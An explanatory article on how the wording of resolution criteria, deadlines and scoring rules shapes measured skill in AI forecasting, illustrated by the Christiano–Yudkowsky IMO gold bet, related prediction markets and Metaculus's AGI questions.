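# How resolution criteria and time horizons shape measured skill in AI forecasting

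## How a forecast about AI is written, settled and scored

AI forecasting means assigning probabilities to future developments in artificial intelligence, such as how well a system will do on a test or the year in which machines will match people at some kind of work. Volunteers make thousands of these forecasts on public websites, and researchers collect more through surveys and tournaments. Unlike ordinary opinions, forecasts can be checked. Once the outcome is known, a formula combines it with the forecaster's probability to produce a score. People who score well over many questions gain a reputation for skill, and readers then rely on them for broader predictions about where AI is heading.

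A forecaster's score depends on how the question was written as well as on the forecaster's judgment. The question writer decides what would have to happen, by what date, and who would judge whether it had. Those decisions matter a lot in AI, because ideas such as "general intelligence" have no agreed test and the question writer has to devise one. Two people with the same beliefs can end up with quite different records because they answered differently worded versions of what looked like the same question.

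### The parts of a question

A forecasting question is a question about the future with written rules for deciding the answer. A simple example is *Will a Google large language model (LLM) be ranked first* (2025), which opened on 3 October 2025 on Good Judgment Open, a public platform run by the forecasting company Good Judgment. The answer would be yes if a Google model ranked first on 12 December in the Text Arena, the website LMArena's ranking of language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) based on its users' votes.

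The event being forecast is a Google model in first place. The resolution criteria are the written rules, sources and dates used to settle a question. Here "first" refers to one named column of LMArena's table. If models from two organizations tie, the one with the higher point score wins, then the one with more votes. The race was close enough to need a tie rule, with Google's best model leading Anthropic's by 1456 points to 1449 on 30 September. Good Judgment Open planned to stop taking forecasts on 11 December and to read the table at about 5 p.m. Eastern time the next day. A question's resolution is its official settlement as yes, no, a number or a date.

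The forecast horizon is the time between a forecast and the outcome, which was 70 days for anyone who answered on opening day. The resolution window is the period in which the event must happen to count. Here the window is a single moment on a scheduled day, which makes this a fixed-date question. Google held first place just before the question opened, so if Good Judgment Open had asked whether a Google model would lead *at any time* before 12 December, the answer would have been yes almost at once. Under the actual wording, the lead could still change before the scheduled day. Over one month while the question was open, the crowd's probability of yes rose from about 74% to 96%.

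Forecasters use the term "operationalization" for turning a vague idea into a checkable question. The vague idea behind this question might be "Google is ahead in AI", and the ranking captures one part of it, namely whose answers people prefer in a chat. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) call the raw version a "proto-question", whose general meaning is clear but whose wording is too loose to settle objectively. Their company, FutureSearch, had AI agents write 14,073 proto-questions and sharpen each one. Other agents checked the results for quality, ambiguity and ease of settling. After those checks and the removal of duplicates, 1,499 questions were left, about one in nine.

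### Who settles it, and what happens when nobody can

On Metaculus, one of the largest forecasting platforms, only administrators can resolve a question. For the few questions its staff consider most consequential, Metaculus may instead appoint a Resolution Council, a person or group named in the criteria. Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract that forecasters agree to when they take part. The criteria override any accompanying background note, even when the note is closer to what the question's author intended.

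Metaculus has two labels for questions it cannot settle. A question resolves as ambiguous when nobody can establish what happened, for instance because news reports conflict. Administrators annul a question when the facts are clear but the rules don't cover them. Before April 2023 the site used "ambiguous" for both. In either case, forecasts on the question receive no score. Bosse and colleagues put Metaculus's historical annulment rate at roughly 8%, against an estimated 4% for their own machine-written questions, though the second figure is based on three failures in a sample of 100 and could plausibly be as high as 8% too.

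The source used to settle a question can also change while the question is open. Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first*, another question about the same leaderboard, needed a note on 27 May 2025 because LMArena had changed its site layout. The note specified which page would now be used to settle the question, which closed in November with "Google" as the answer.

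### Scoring a yes or a no

The oldest of the common scores comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried that forecasters at the US Weather Bureau would study the marking scheme instead of the sky, and wanted a score that gave them no reason to. In its modern form, with *p* for the stated probability of yes and *o* for the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), it is

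Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Lower Brier scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a certain but wrong one scores 1, and a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whatever the outcome. Brier's original formula added the squared errors for "yes" and "no", so it ran from 0 to 2, and scores on that scale need to be halved for comparison with current ones.

The log score depends only on the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

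log score = ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

Higher scores are better. The best possible score is 0, and a forecast that gave 0% to the actual outcome scores minus infinity. The scores for 70% and 90% forecasts are below, with 50% for comparison.

| Stated probability of yes | Brier, if yes | Brier, if no | Log, if yes | Log, if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
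| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | −0.36 | −1.20 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | −0.11 | −2.30 |

Raising a forecast from 70% to 90% improves the Brier score by 0.08 if the answer is yes and worsens it by 0.32 if the answer is no. Because the loss is four times the gain, the higher forecast has a better expected score only if the probability of yes is above 80%. Under the log score, the threshold is about 81%.

The log score and the Brier score diverge for forecasts near 0% or 100%. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9%. Under the log score, the forecaster gains 0.009 if right and loses 2.3 if wrong. Under the Brier score, the same move loses less than 0.02 if wrong. The log score also penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence. Bosse (2026), in *Scoring rules in scoringutils*, compares forecasts of 85% and 55% for an event with a true probability of 70%.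 The average Brier penalty is the same for both, while the log penalty is about 0.072 for the 85% forecast and 0.047 for the 55% forecast. The choice of score therefore matters more for forecasters who are nearly sure about AI, in either direction, than for those who stay between 20% and 80%.

Both scores are proper scoring rules, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability of yes is *q* and reports *r*. The penalty is (1 − *r*)² with probability *q*, and *r*² with probability 1 − *q*, so the expected penalty is

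*q*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *q*)*r*² = (*r* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

Under the Brier score, a forecaster who believes an event has probability *q* and reports *r* expects a penalty of (*r* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). Only the first term depends on the report, and it is zero when *r* equals *q* and positive otherwise, so only reporting *q* minimizes the expected penalty. Someone who believes 70% expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 70%, 0.25 for reporting 90%, and 0.30 for reporting 100%. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines this property, strict propriety, for forecasts of every kind and shows that the log score also has it.

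Many natural-looking scoring rules reward forecasters for reporting probabilities they don't believe. Metaculus gives the example of a rule that encourages exaggeration because the score is the probability placed on the actual outcome. If the question is whether a fair die will land on six, a forecaster who reports the true 17% scores 0.72 on average, and one who reports 5% scores 0.80.

A proper scoring rule encourages forecasters to report their true beliefs about how a question will resolve, which may differ from their beliefs about what AI can do. A forecaster may be confident that AI will soon do a certain job well but expect the official test not to show it, in which case the honest forecast is a low probability. Later readers will misread that number if they take it as an estimate of AI's abilities.

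### Scoring a number or a date

The answer to many AI forecasting questions is a quantity. Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026) concerns Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 very hard academic questions on which the best model's score was 38.3% in early February 2026. An early crowd forecast assigned a 34% probability to a top score between 50% and 55%, 45% to one between 55% and 65%, 21% to one between 65% and 75%, and 0% to any other score.

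The usual score for such a forecast is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, which *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces to Matheson and Winkler in 1976. With *F*(*x*) for the forecast probability that the result will be *x* or lower, and *y* for the actual result,

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*x*) − **1**{*x* ≥ *y*})² d*x*

where **1**{*x* ≥ *y*} is 1 if *x* is at least *y* and 0 if not. The formula is less forbidding than it looks. For any threshold, say 60%, the forecast implies a probability that the result will fall at or below it, and once the result is in, that probability has an ordinary Brier score. The CRPS adds up those Brier scores over all thresholds. Lower is better, and the answer comes in the units of the question.

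If each range's probability is spread evenly within the range, the crowd's forecast would have a CRPS of about 1.9 percentage points for a final mark of 60%, and about 16.6 for a mark of 80%. A single-number forecast of 60% would score 0 in the first case and 20 in the second, because its CRPS is the size of the miss. Under the log score, the crowd's forecast would get minus infinity for a mark of either 76% or 80%, because it gave no probability to marks of 75% or more. Metaculus scores its number and date questions by the log of the forecast's density at the outcome, with a small minimum density for every forecast to avoid infinite penalties. A narrow forecast that just misses can therefore be penalized heavily on Metaculus but very little under the CRPS.

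### Calibration, baselines and luck

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen. Of the things a well-calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely, about 70% happen. Brier checked this on 85 rain forecasts. Rain fell half the time when his colleagues gave it a probability of 80% or more, and 7% of the time when they gave it less than 20%. They could tell wet periods from dry ones but were too sure of rain.

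Good calibration by itself proves little, since a forecaster can get it by quoting the long-run average every day. Bosse and colleagues split the Brier score to show what else goes in:

Brier score = calibration error − refinement + uncertainty

Refinement measures how well the forecaster separates questions that resolve yes from those that resolve no. Uncertainty depends only on the share of questions that resolve yes, so it is the same for everyone who answers the set. When the team tested several AI models on its 1,499 questions, GPT-5 Mini was slightly better calibrated than the larger GPT-5 (an error of 0.015 against 0.018), but its Brier score was worse (0.155 against 0.149) because its refinement was weaker.

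These figures mean little without a baseline, a simple forecast against which to measure skill. Gneiting and Raftery give the general form of a skill score. For the Brier score, skill is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's score to the baseline's, so 0 means no better than the baseline and 1 means perfect. The best model in Bosse and colleagues' test, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 0.134. Its skill is 46% against a baseline that forecasts 50% on every question, which scores 0.25. However, about 29% of the questions resolved yes, and a baseline that always forecasts 29% scores 0.207, which reduces the model's skill to 35%. For AI benchmarks, the common baselines are "no change" and "the trend continues". In a year of rapid progress, almost any forecaster who expects improvement will beat "no change", but the trend is much harder to beat.

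Luck is the other difficulty, because a single outcome is very weak evidence about whether 70% was the right probability. If 70% was exactly right and a rival said 90%, the rival still gets the better score whenever the answer is yes, which is seven times in ten. The rival falls behind only on average, over many questions, and how many depends on how far apart the forecasters are. If the true probability is always 70%, a forecaster who says 70% beats one who says 60% by an average of 0.01 per question on the Brier score, with a standard deviation of about 0.09. It takes about 340 independent questions for that lead to reach twice its standard error.

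Forecasting questions about AI are seldom independent. If progress speeds up, AI systems' scores rise on many benchmarks together, and a forecaster who expected this does better on all the related questions. In a 2024 analysis of its contest between human and AI forecasters, Metaculus listed AI progress among the topics with related questions and proposed giving such questions less weight. Three linked thresholds on one quantity would count as one and a half questions. By that reasoning, a tournament with 50 questions on AI may provide far fewer than 50 independent tests of skill.

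### A score belongs to a forecaster and a set of questions

Two forecasters whose probabilities are exactly right can still get different Brier scores, entirely because of the questions they answer. A forecaster who answers questions with a true probability of 95% averages 0.0475, while one who answers coin flips averages 0.25. For this reason, Gneiting and Raftery hold that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to the same set of situations.

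In the 2024 Metaculus contest, one of the platform's own bots ranked 40th on the bot leaderboard but first in a head-to-head comparison with professional forecasters, which used only the questions both had answered. Part of the reason was a single question about a music award, on which the bot gave 1% to an event that happened. The professionals had not forecast that question, so the bot's error counted only on the leaderboard. Metaculus attributes such swings mostly to noise, and the same analysis found that rankings still shifted considerably after more than 100 questions. Records that look alike can also differ in which questions people chose to answer and in how long their forecasts stood, since Metaculus averages scores over time.

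### Fast and slow views, and three choices by the author

Arguments about AI forecasts are usually between people with the fast view, who expect AI capabilities to advance more quickly than other forecasters expect, and people with the slow view, who expect them to advance more slowly. Neither term implies that progress is welcome or that the people it describes are better forecasters. On the Humanity's Last Exam question, people with the slow view would have put more weight near the starting mark of 38.3%, and people with the fast view would have put more on 75% and above. The LMArena question does not separate the two groups, because Google could lead at any pace of progress.

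The writer of a question that separates the two groups has to choose what counts as the event, when it must happen, and what to do if the result is unclear. Each choice can raise or lower either group's measured skill.

Suppose one forecaster gives a 90% chance that AI will match professional programmers by the end of a given year, and another gives 30%. If the question writer uses a benchmark as the test, the answer may be yes, and their Brier scores would be 0.01 and 0.49. If the writer requires evidence from real workplaces, the answer may be no, and the scores would be 0.81 and 0.09. Careful forecasters would adjust their probabilities to suit the wording, but people arguing about the results in public afterwards are rarely that careful.

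Missing a deadline by one day can also make a forecast's score much worse. In a set of predictions built around continued rapid progress, Ren put 85% on an AI system passing 90% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by the end of August 2026. A forecast like that gets a Brier score of 0.02 if a system first passes 90% on 31 August, and 0.72 if it does so on 1 September. Such a question can also resolve yes on any day up to the deadline but no only at the deadline, so any count taken midway makes people who lean towards yes look more accurate than they are.

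Question writers handle unclear results in very different ways. If LMArena closed permanently, Metaculus's administrators would by default look for an equivalent source. Good Judgment Open promises further instructions if LMArena changes how it presents its data. For Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, a market on a combined measure of AI ability, the person resolving it may adjust the scores if their meaning changes. Accrue's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?* resolves to no if the leaderboard disappears permanently. If that happened in June, before any model had reached the mark, and models then kept improving, a 90% forecast of yes would score 0.81 under Accrue's rule. The same forecast would score 0.01 if an administrator found a substitute ranking that showed the mark passed, and it would receive no score if the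 question were annulled.

That default hurts people with the fast view, but others hurt those with the slow view. Metaculus warns against questions that have no clear way to resolve no and so can realistically only resolve yes or be annulled. Someone with the slow view can be right about such a question for years and never receive a score for it.

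## The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad: one result, several answers

In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) for the first time. The IMO is a yearly contest in which school students attempt three problems on each of two days, with four and a half hours per day. Each problem is worth seven points, for a perfect score of 42. About 8% of contestants win gold, according to *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025). Forecasters had been putting probabilities on an AI gold medal for years, in a private bet, on betting sites and in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which a later section covers. After the July result, some of their questions resolved yes and others didn't.

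### The bet

The AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky had long disagreed about how AI would advance. Christiano expected fairly continuous progress, while Yudkowsky thought sudden jumps were more likely. In November 2021 they looked for questions on which their forecasts differed, and the Olympiad was one of the few they found.

In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, published in February 2022, Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025, counting only AIs built before the contest in question. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years. Yudkowsky appears never to have given a number for that, although Christiano invited one.

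Yudkowsky held the fast view and Christiano the slow one, but neither thought gold was likely. One commenter guessed that most people working in deep learning would put the probability above 16%. Christiano admitted that this made him uneasy, and he would have preferred Yudkowsky to hold the more unusual opinion.

Yudkowsky's 16% originally referred to the IMO Grand Challenge, a set of draft rules for an AI attempt at the contest. Under those rules, the AI receives problems and submits answers in Lean, a language for machine-checkable proofs. It gets the same time as a human and no partial credit. Its developers must also release it as open source before the first day of the contest, so that others can reproduce the result. Yudkowsky called this requirement a "foolish little real-world obstacle", because a company could have a gold-level system and not publish it. Yudkowsky wrote that the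 16% was for the technical capability existing by the end of 2025.

Christiano's version kept the time limit and dropped the open-source rule. It also required a system that existed before the contest, which is a little stricter than requiring the capability to exist by the end of the year. Nobody resolved this difference at the time.

Christiano thought the bet was a poor test of their deeper disagreement, because it mostly checked one intuition about automated theorem proving, a field he had never worked in. Yudkowsky had offered other candidates, such as the world economy doubling within four years or someone spending $10 trillion to train a single model, which he thought were likelier under Christiano's view of the future than under his own. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth but saw no good way to pay out, because if Yudkowsky expected the world to end before the boom, he could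 collect only when the end was already close. The Olympiad was less important than these questions, but its date and medal table made a bet on it easier to settle.

### Which problem is the hardest?

Christiano wrote a rule in advance for deciding which problem would count as the hardest. It would be problem 6, the last of the second day, unless problem 6 was geometry, or problem 3 was combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement) and problem 6 was algebra. In either case, it would be problem 3. The exceptions follow from what Christiano expected to be easy for machines. Christiano thought ordinary software could solve most Olympiad geometry if somebody tried hard enough.

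Commenters found flaws within days. One pointed out that problem 3 of the 2005 contest was an inequality that suitable software could prove in one line. Christiano replied that there was perhaps a 10% chance that an inequality of this kind would be in the "hardest" slot in one of the four contests, and a 50% chance that a serious effort would then solve it. Together these give 5%, which is already above the 4% forecast. Christiano kept the forecast unchanged and agreed to lose credit if it failed on a technicality.

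A former jury member of the Romanian Master of Mathematics, another elite contest, had the opposite complaint, that 4% and 8% were too close together. The commenter noted that five of the six problems in 2015 were of types that a specialized program might solve. A machine could have scored 35 points that year without coming close to solving problem 6, a combinatorics question.

The exceptions made a difference in 2024. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that the company's systems solved four of the six problems that July. They solved problem 6, which was algebra, but not problem 3, which was combinatorics. Christiano's rule therefore made problem 3 the hardest, and the result did not count against the forecast. If the rule had simply been "problem 6", only the time limit would have kept the result from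 counting against it, because the company's AlphaProof system needed up to three days.

### What happened in July 2025

OpenAI announced its result on Saturday 19 July, soon after the closing ceremony, and Google DeepMind followed on Monday. Both used large language models that wrote proofs in ordinary mathematical English. Both scored 35 of 42, exactly the threshold for gold, solving problems 1 to 5 but not problem 6. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), which collects statements from those involved, reports that OpenAI had three former medalists grade each proof, while the Olympiad's coordinators graded Google DeepMind's.

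Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) lists the problems alongside difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. A rating of 50 means a problem is "brutal".

| Problem | Field | Difficulty | Solved by the two AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Yes |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Yes |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Yes |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Yes |
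| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Yes |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | No |

Neither of Christiano's exceptions applied, so problem 6 counted as the hardest, and no AI solved it. His 4% forecast on that question looks excellent, but Yudkowsky did better on whether an AI would win gold, which did happen. If problem 6 had been a geometry question, the rule would have used problem 3 instead. Both systems solved that problem, so Christiano would have lost on both questions.

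Whether the forecast of a gold medal had come true depended on conditions that outsiders couldn't check. The mathematician Terence Tao warned that small changes in format can turn students who would struggle to get bronze into reliable gold medalists. His examples included giving students days instead of hours, and letting the team leader submit only the best of six attempts and withdraw quietly if nobody succeeds. Tao declined to comment on any AI result whose makers had not disclosed their method beforehand.

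Christiano had anticipated much of this in a comment beneath Manifold's market on the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The AI had to exist before 15 July 2025 and finish each day's problems within 4.5 hours. A company couldn't make a hundred full attempts and report the best one. Christiano would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible, and give it the benefit of the doubt about late adjustments if the attempt came within a week of the contest. These defaults favored a yes resolution, and they mattered because nobody outside OpenAI could inspect its model.

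Christiano also cleared up the remaining confusion about "the end of 2025". One trader had argued that running a new model on the 2024 problems should count, as long as the model had never seen them, and another had disagreed and bet accordingly. Christiano replied on Manifold that only the 2025 contest would now count. According to a comment under the original post, Christiano conceded after the July announcements and the market resolved yes.

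### What the bet was worth

Christiano had worked out the stakes in advance, in units of information. When two people forecast the same event, the credit that one earns from the other is the logarithm, to base 2, of the ratio of the probabilities they gave to what happened. It is the difference between their log scores, converted into bits. For a gold medal,

log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit to Yudkowsky

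and for no gold medal,

log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits to Christiano

or about an eighth of a bit. The lopsidedness is fair. Both men thought gold unlikely, so a failure was what both expected and could hardly tell them apart. On average Yudkowsky would gain from the bet if the true chance of gold was above roughly 11.6%, and Christiano would gain if it was lower.

Christiano at first wrote that, after a gold medal, someone who had trusted him and Yudkowsky equally should give Yudkowsky twice the weight, a one-bit update. A commenter thought a factor of 1.05 was more reasonable, since neither man had spent more than a few hours on the question. Christiano moved the claim to a footnote and agreed that readers might reasonably not update much.

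Yudkowsky's credit also depends on which of Christiano's forecasts goes into the formula. Early in the conversation, before looking at any past problems, Christiano had said "<4%" for the end of 2025. Against that forecast, Yudkowsky would have earned at least two bits. Christiano later wrote on Manifold that 10% would have been the right forecast for a looser wording, in which a company could attempt the 2025 problems until the end of the year. Against 10%, Yudkowsky earns 0.68 bits. Christiano moved from 4% to 8% in less than a week, without any news about AI, after he looked up old problems and found that a contestant could sometimes win gold by solving only four.

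If Yudkowsky had doubled Christiano's 4% forecast for the hardest problem, as he did with gold, and said 8%, Christiano would have gained only 0.06 bits when no AI solved it. People with the slow view face this difficulty whenever they forecast unlikely events. They are right most of the time but gain little credit for it, and a single miss loses them more than they gain from many successes.

On the Brier score, both men did badly on gold.

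| Question | Outcome | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Always 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold by the 2025 contest | Yes | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| Hardest problem by the 2025 contest | No | 0.002 | no forecast | 0.25 |

Yudkowsky won the bet with a score nearly three times as bad as a coin flip's. The win shows only that his 16% was closer to the outcome than Christiano's 8%. It's weak evidence that Yudkowsky could forecast mathematics well, as any result from a single question would be. Even if 16% had been exactly the right probability, there would have been no gold about five times in six. Christiano averages 0.42 over the two questions, which is also worse than a coin flip, but including the second question makes Christiano look better in a comparison because Yudkowsky didn't answer it.

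The crowd on Manifold beat both of them. In the market's first days one trader pushed the price down from 58% to 40%, which would score 0.36. By early 2025 the price had reached 82%, for a score of 0.03, but by July, shortly before the contest, it had fallen to 45%, for a score of 0.30. The crowd was thus more accurate in early 2025 than just before the event. The 40% price is less reliable than it looks. The trader who pushed it down complained that the bet would lock up money for years, which gave others who thought 40% absurd a good reason not to bet against it.

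### Four markets on the same medal

Manifold's market on the bet was one of several with quite different rules, though some traders thought they were betting on the same event.

Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) also required that people outside the company be able to run the model before the contest. The condition was meant to keep information about the problems from leaking into the model, and its creator would have accepted access by a few external safety testers. One trader sold all their yes shares beforehand because a lab might reach gold and then need months to prepare the model for release. When OpenAI announced its gold-level result, it said it would not release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months. The market resolved no on 29 July.

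The creator relied on MathArena, a project that had tested the public models on the 2025 problems and found none close to gold. A trader objected that a new paper reported a gold-level result from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already public. The creator answered that the result relied on giving the model hints and sampling one solution 20 times, and that anyone can get a perfect score by pasting the solutions into the prompt. The creator also offered to refund yes bettors at double their winnings if the same prompting strategy reached gold or near-gold on the 2026 problems. The creator later wondered whether the criteria should have depended on when the AI wrote its solutions instead of who could use it. That would have been closer to the worry about leaks, and OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's systems might have passed.

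Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)* allowed closed models and proofs in either Lean or English. Reliable publications had to report the result by 20 August, one month after the contest ended. The deadline was meant to limit cheating, since a model developed later might have been trained on the published solutions. Traders pointed out that a company could still adjust its system after seeing the problems. The creator agreed, but saw no way to forbid this without an open-source requirement, which would have excluded most serious attempts. The July announcements met these conditions a month before the deadline.

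Polymarket, where people bet real money, had the simplest headline but the strangest rules. Its market drew about $1 million in volume from 929 traders, according to Struct, a site that tracks trading there. The market would resolve yes if "any AI" won gold by 31 December 2025, but yes also required one of its resolution sources, the IMO Grand Challenge or the AIMO Prize, to show that an AI had won its challenge or prize.

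Neither was likely to do so. In November 2024, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had called the Grand Challenge "basically an inactive idea from many years ago" in a discussion among Lean users that Rute had opened (*2nd AIMO Progress Prize*, 2024). Its founder had lost interest after concluding that proofs in ordinary language were the way forward, and both companies won gold with such proofs eight months later. The AIMO Prize was active and offered $5 million for the first gold-standard AI, but a winner has to enter an approved competition and share its model publicly. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had done neither. In the last recorded trades on Polymarket, a share that would pay $1 if the market resolved yes cost a tenth of a cent.

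| Market | What had to happen | Who or what decided | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, the bet | Gold by the 2025 contest, with an AI built beforehand | Yudkowsky or Christiano | Yes |
| Manifold, public models | Gold in 2025 with a model outsiders could already run | The market's creator | No |
| Manifold, one-month limit | Gold in 2025, reported by 20 August | Reliable publications | Yes, by its rules |
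| Polymarket | Gold by 31 December 2025 | Grand Challenge or AIMO Prize | Yes priced at 0.1% |

Suppose two forecasters ignore the resolution rules, and one puts 70% on all four markets while the other puts 30%. If Polymarket's market resolves no, as its traders expected, two of the four resolve yes and two no. Both forecasters then average a Brier score of 0.29, which is worse than answering 50% every time and doesn't reflect their disagreement about AI. A third forecaster with no opinion on mathematics could have beaten them both by reading the rules and noticing the dead sources.

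Before the contest, one trader remarked on Manifold that the real-money markets stood near 30% while Manifold's stood near 70%. Another guessed correctly that the real-money questions were about open-source AI. Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* also depended on the Grand Challenge's committee and on XTX Markets, the trading firm behind the AIMO Prize. The 30% was not a reliable measure of what real-money traders thought of AI's mathematical ability, because much of the gap could have come from doubts that a winner would publish its model.

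### How much the medal showed

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, argued that little could be learned from even the undisputed part of the result. The five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve. Google's Deep Think model had solved a problem rated 30 for difficulty from the US national olympiad that spring, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 at the 2024 IMO. Five of the six problems in 2025 were rated 25 or lower, which had happened only once before since 2000, and the sixth was far harder than anything an AI had solved. The contest therefore lacked the problems of intermediate difficulty needed to test for new ability. Solving the five easier problems was an advance in reliability, since each model had a single submission and made no logical slips. Failing on the sixth ruled out only extremely rapid progress.

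*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reaches a nearly opposite conclusion from the same scores. It treats the method as the surprising part, because both companies used general-purpose language models without tools, whereas Google's 2024 system was specialized and had more time. Traders on prediction markets had also thought gold unlikely. Epoch AI's tally of earlier results covers which problems AI could solve but gives less information about how general the methods were.

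Epoch AI's argument matters less for the bet than it seems to, because it compares July 2025 with the preceding few months, while Yudkowsky and Christiano were forecasting from 2021, when no AI system was close to solving five Olympiad problems. Shortly before the result, Christiano put public progress in AI mathematics over those four years at about the 90th percentile of expectations. That supports the fast view, however hard the problems were in one particular year. Epoch AI's argument does weaken the case for using gold as a measure. Christiano had said from the start that medals were a noisy measure for machines, because an easy set of problems could be enough to win one, and partly for that reason he forecast the hardest problem separately.

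Christiano's window closed with the 2025 contest, where no AI solved problem 6, so the 4% forecast scored a near-perfect 0.002. That score depends heavily on the closing date. If the bet had also covered the 2026 contest, Christiano had raised the forecast to 5% to allow for it, and an AI had solved the hardest problem that year, the score would have been 0.90.

Polymarket opened a market for 2026 with the same wording and the same two sources. Struct's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026* shows yes trading at 82 cents that June. Traders may have expected someone to win the AIMO Prize or Polymarket to resolve the market by its headline this time, and the price is consistent with both.

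## Metaculus's questions on general AI

The Olympiad bet covered one ability and ended on a known date. In 2020 Metaculus opened two questions on a much broader and vaguer subject, the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means AI with the range of a human mind. One is about the first "weakly general" AI system, and the other, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), is about the first general one. Each has attracted more than 1,700 forecasters, and people who write about AI often quote the two median dates as estimates of when AGI will arrive. To make AGI checkable, both questions define it by a list of tests, and the dates depend heavily on which tests are listed.

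### Four tests and one system

A system has to pass four tests to count as weakly general. One is a Turing test, in which judges chat by text with a machine and a person and try to tell which is which. The test has to be of the type that would earn a chatbot the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a yearly contest. Another is the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of multiple-choice questions that require everyday knowledge, on which the system has to score at least 90%. In a typical question, a trophy won't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big, and the system has to work out what "it" refers to.

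The system must also match the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the US college admission exam, which took a score of 600 in 2016. It has to do this from images of the exam pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data. The remaining test is Montezuma's Revenge, a 1984 video game that is hard for machines because players earn points only after long sequences of correct moves. Using only the screen and the standard controls, the system has to learn to explore all 24 rooms in less than 100 hours of play.

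One unified system has to do all four tasks. It should be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report on its progress during the game. This rule is meant to exclude a combination of four specialized programs.

The explainer *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* gives both this list and the stricter one for "general" AI. The stricter list also appears in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*. In that version, the Turing test lasts two hours, participants can send images and audio as well as text, and judges are told to ask difficult questions to expose the machine. The system must be able to direct a robot to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car, or something similar, from written instructions. It must average at least 90% on a large set of questions from many academic fields and solve programming problems on the first attempt. Passing the Turing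 test once is enough if Metaculus's administrators consider the test well designed.

### The last test sets the date

When a question bundles several tests, it resolves on the date of the last pass. If *T*₁ to *T*₄ are the dates on which a system passes each test, the answer is

*T* = max(*T*₁, *T*₂, *T*₃, *T*₄)

The probability that *T* falls before a deadline can't be higher than the probability of passing the least likely of the four tests by then. Suppose a forecaster gives each test an 80% chance of being passed by a certain year. The probability of passing all four is 80% if the tests are always passed or failed together, but only 41% (0.8⁴) if they are independent. Results on AI tests tend to improve together, so the right probability is usually somewhere in between.

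The maximum also hides most of what a forecaster got right or wrong. For example, two people might each predict a year for every test, and AI might then pass the four tests in 2022, 2024, 2026 and 2029.

| Test | What happens | Fast view | Slow view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd schemas | 2022 | 2022 | 2027 |
| SAT mathematics | 2024 | 2024 | 2029 |
| Turing test | 2026 | 2026 | 2029 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2029 | 2026 | 2025 |
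| All four | 2029 | 2026 | 2029 |

Only the bottom row counts towards a score. For a forecast of a single date, the CRPS is the gap between the forecast and the actual date, so the forecaster with the fast view scores 3 years and the one with the slow view scores a perfect 0. Yet the first was exactly right on three tests and three years out on the other, while the second missed all four by an average of more than four years. The unified-system rule can delay resolution further, because if a different system passed each test, the question stays open until a single system can pass all four.

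The last requirement to be met may be playing the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, because AI companies compete on programming and mathematics and have little commercial reason to teach a chatbot the game. The blog post *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* suggests that existing methods could probably handle it if someone scaled them up. It names Gato, a Google DeepMind model trained on hundreds of different tasks, and Dreamer-v3, an algorithm that learns by practicing in its own simulation of a game. If that is right, when AI meets this requirement depends more on developers' priorities than on the limits of the technology.

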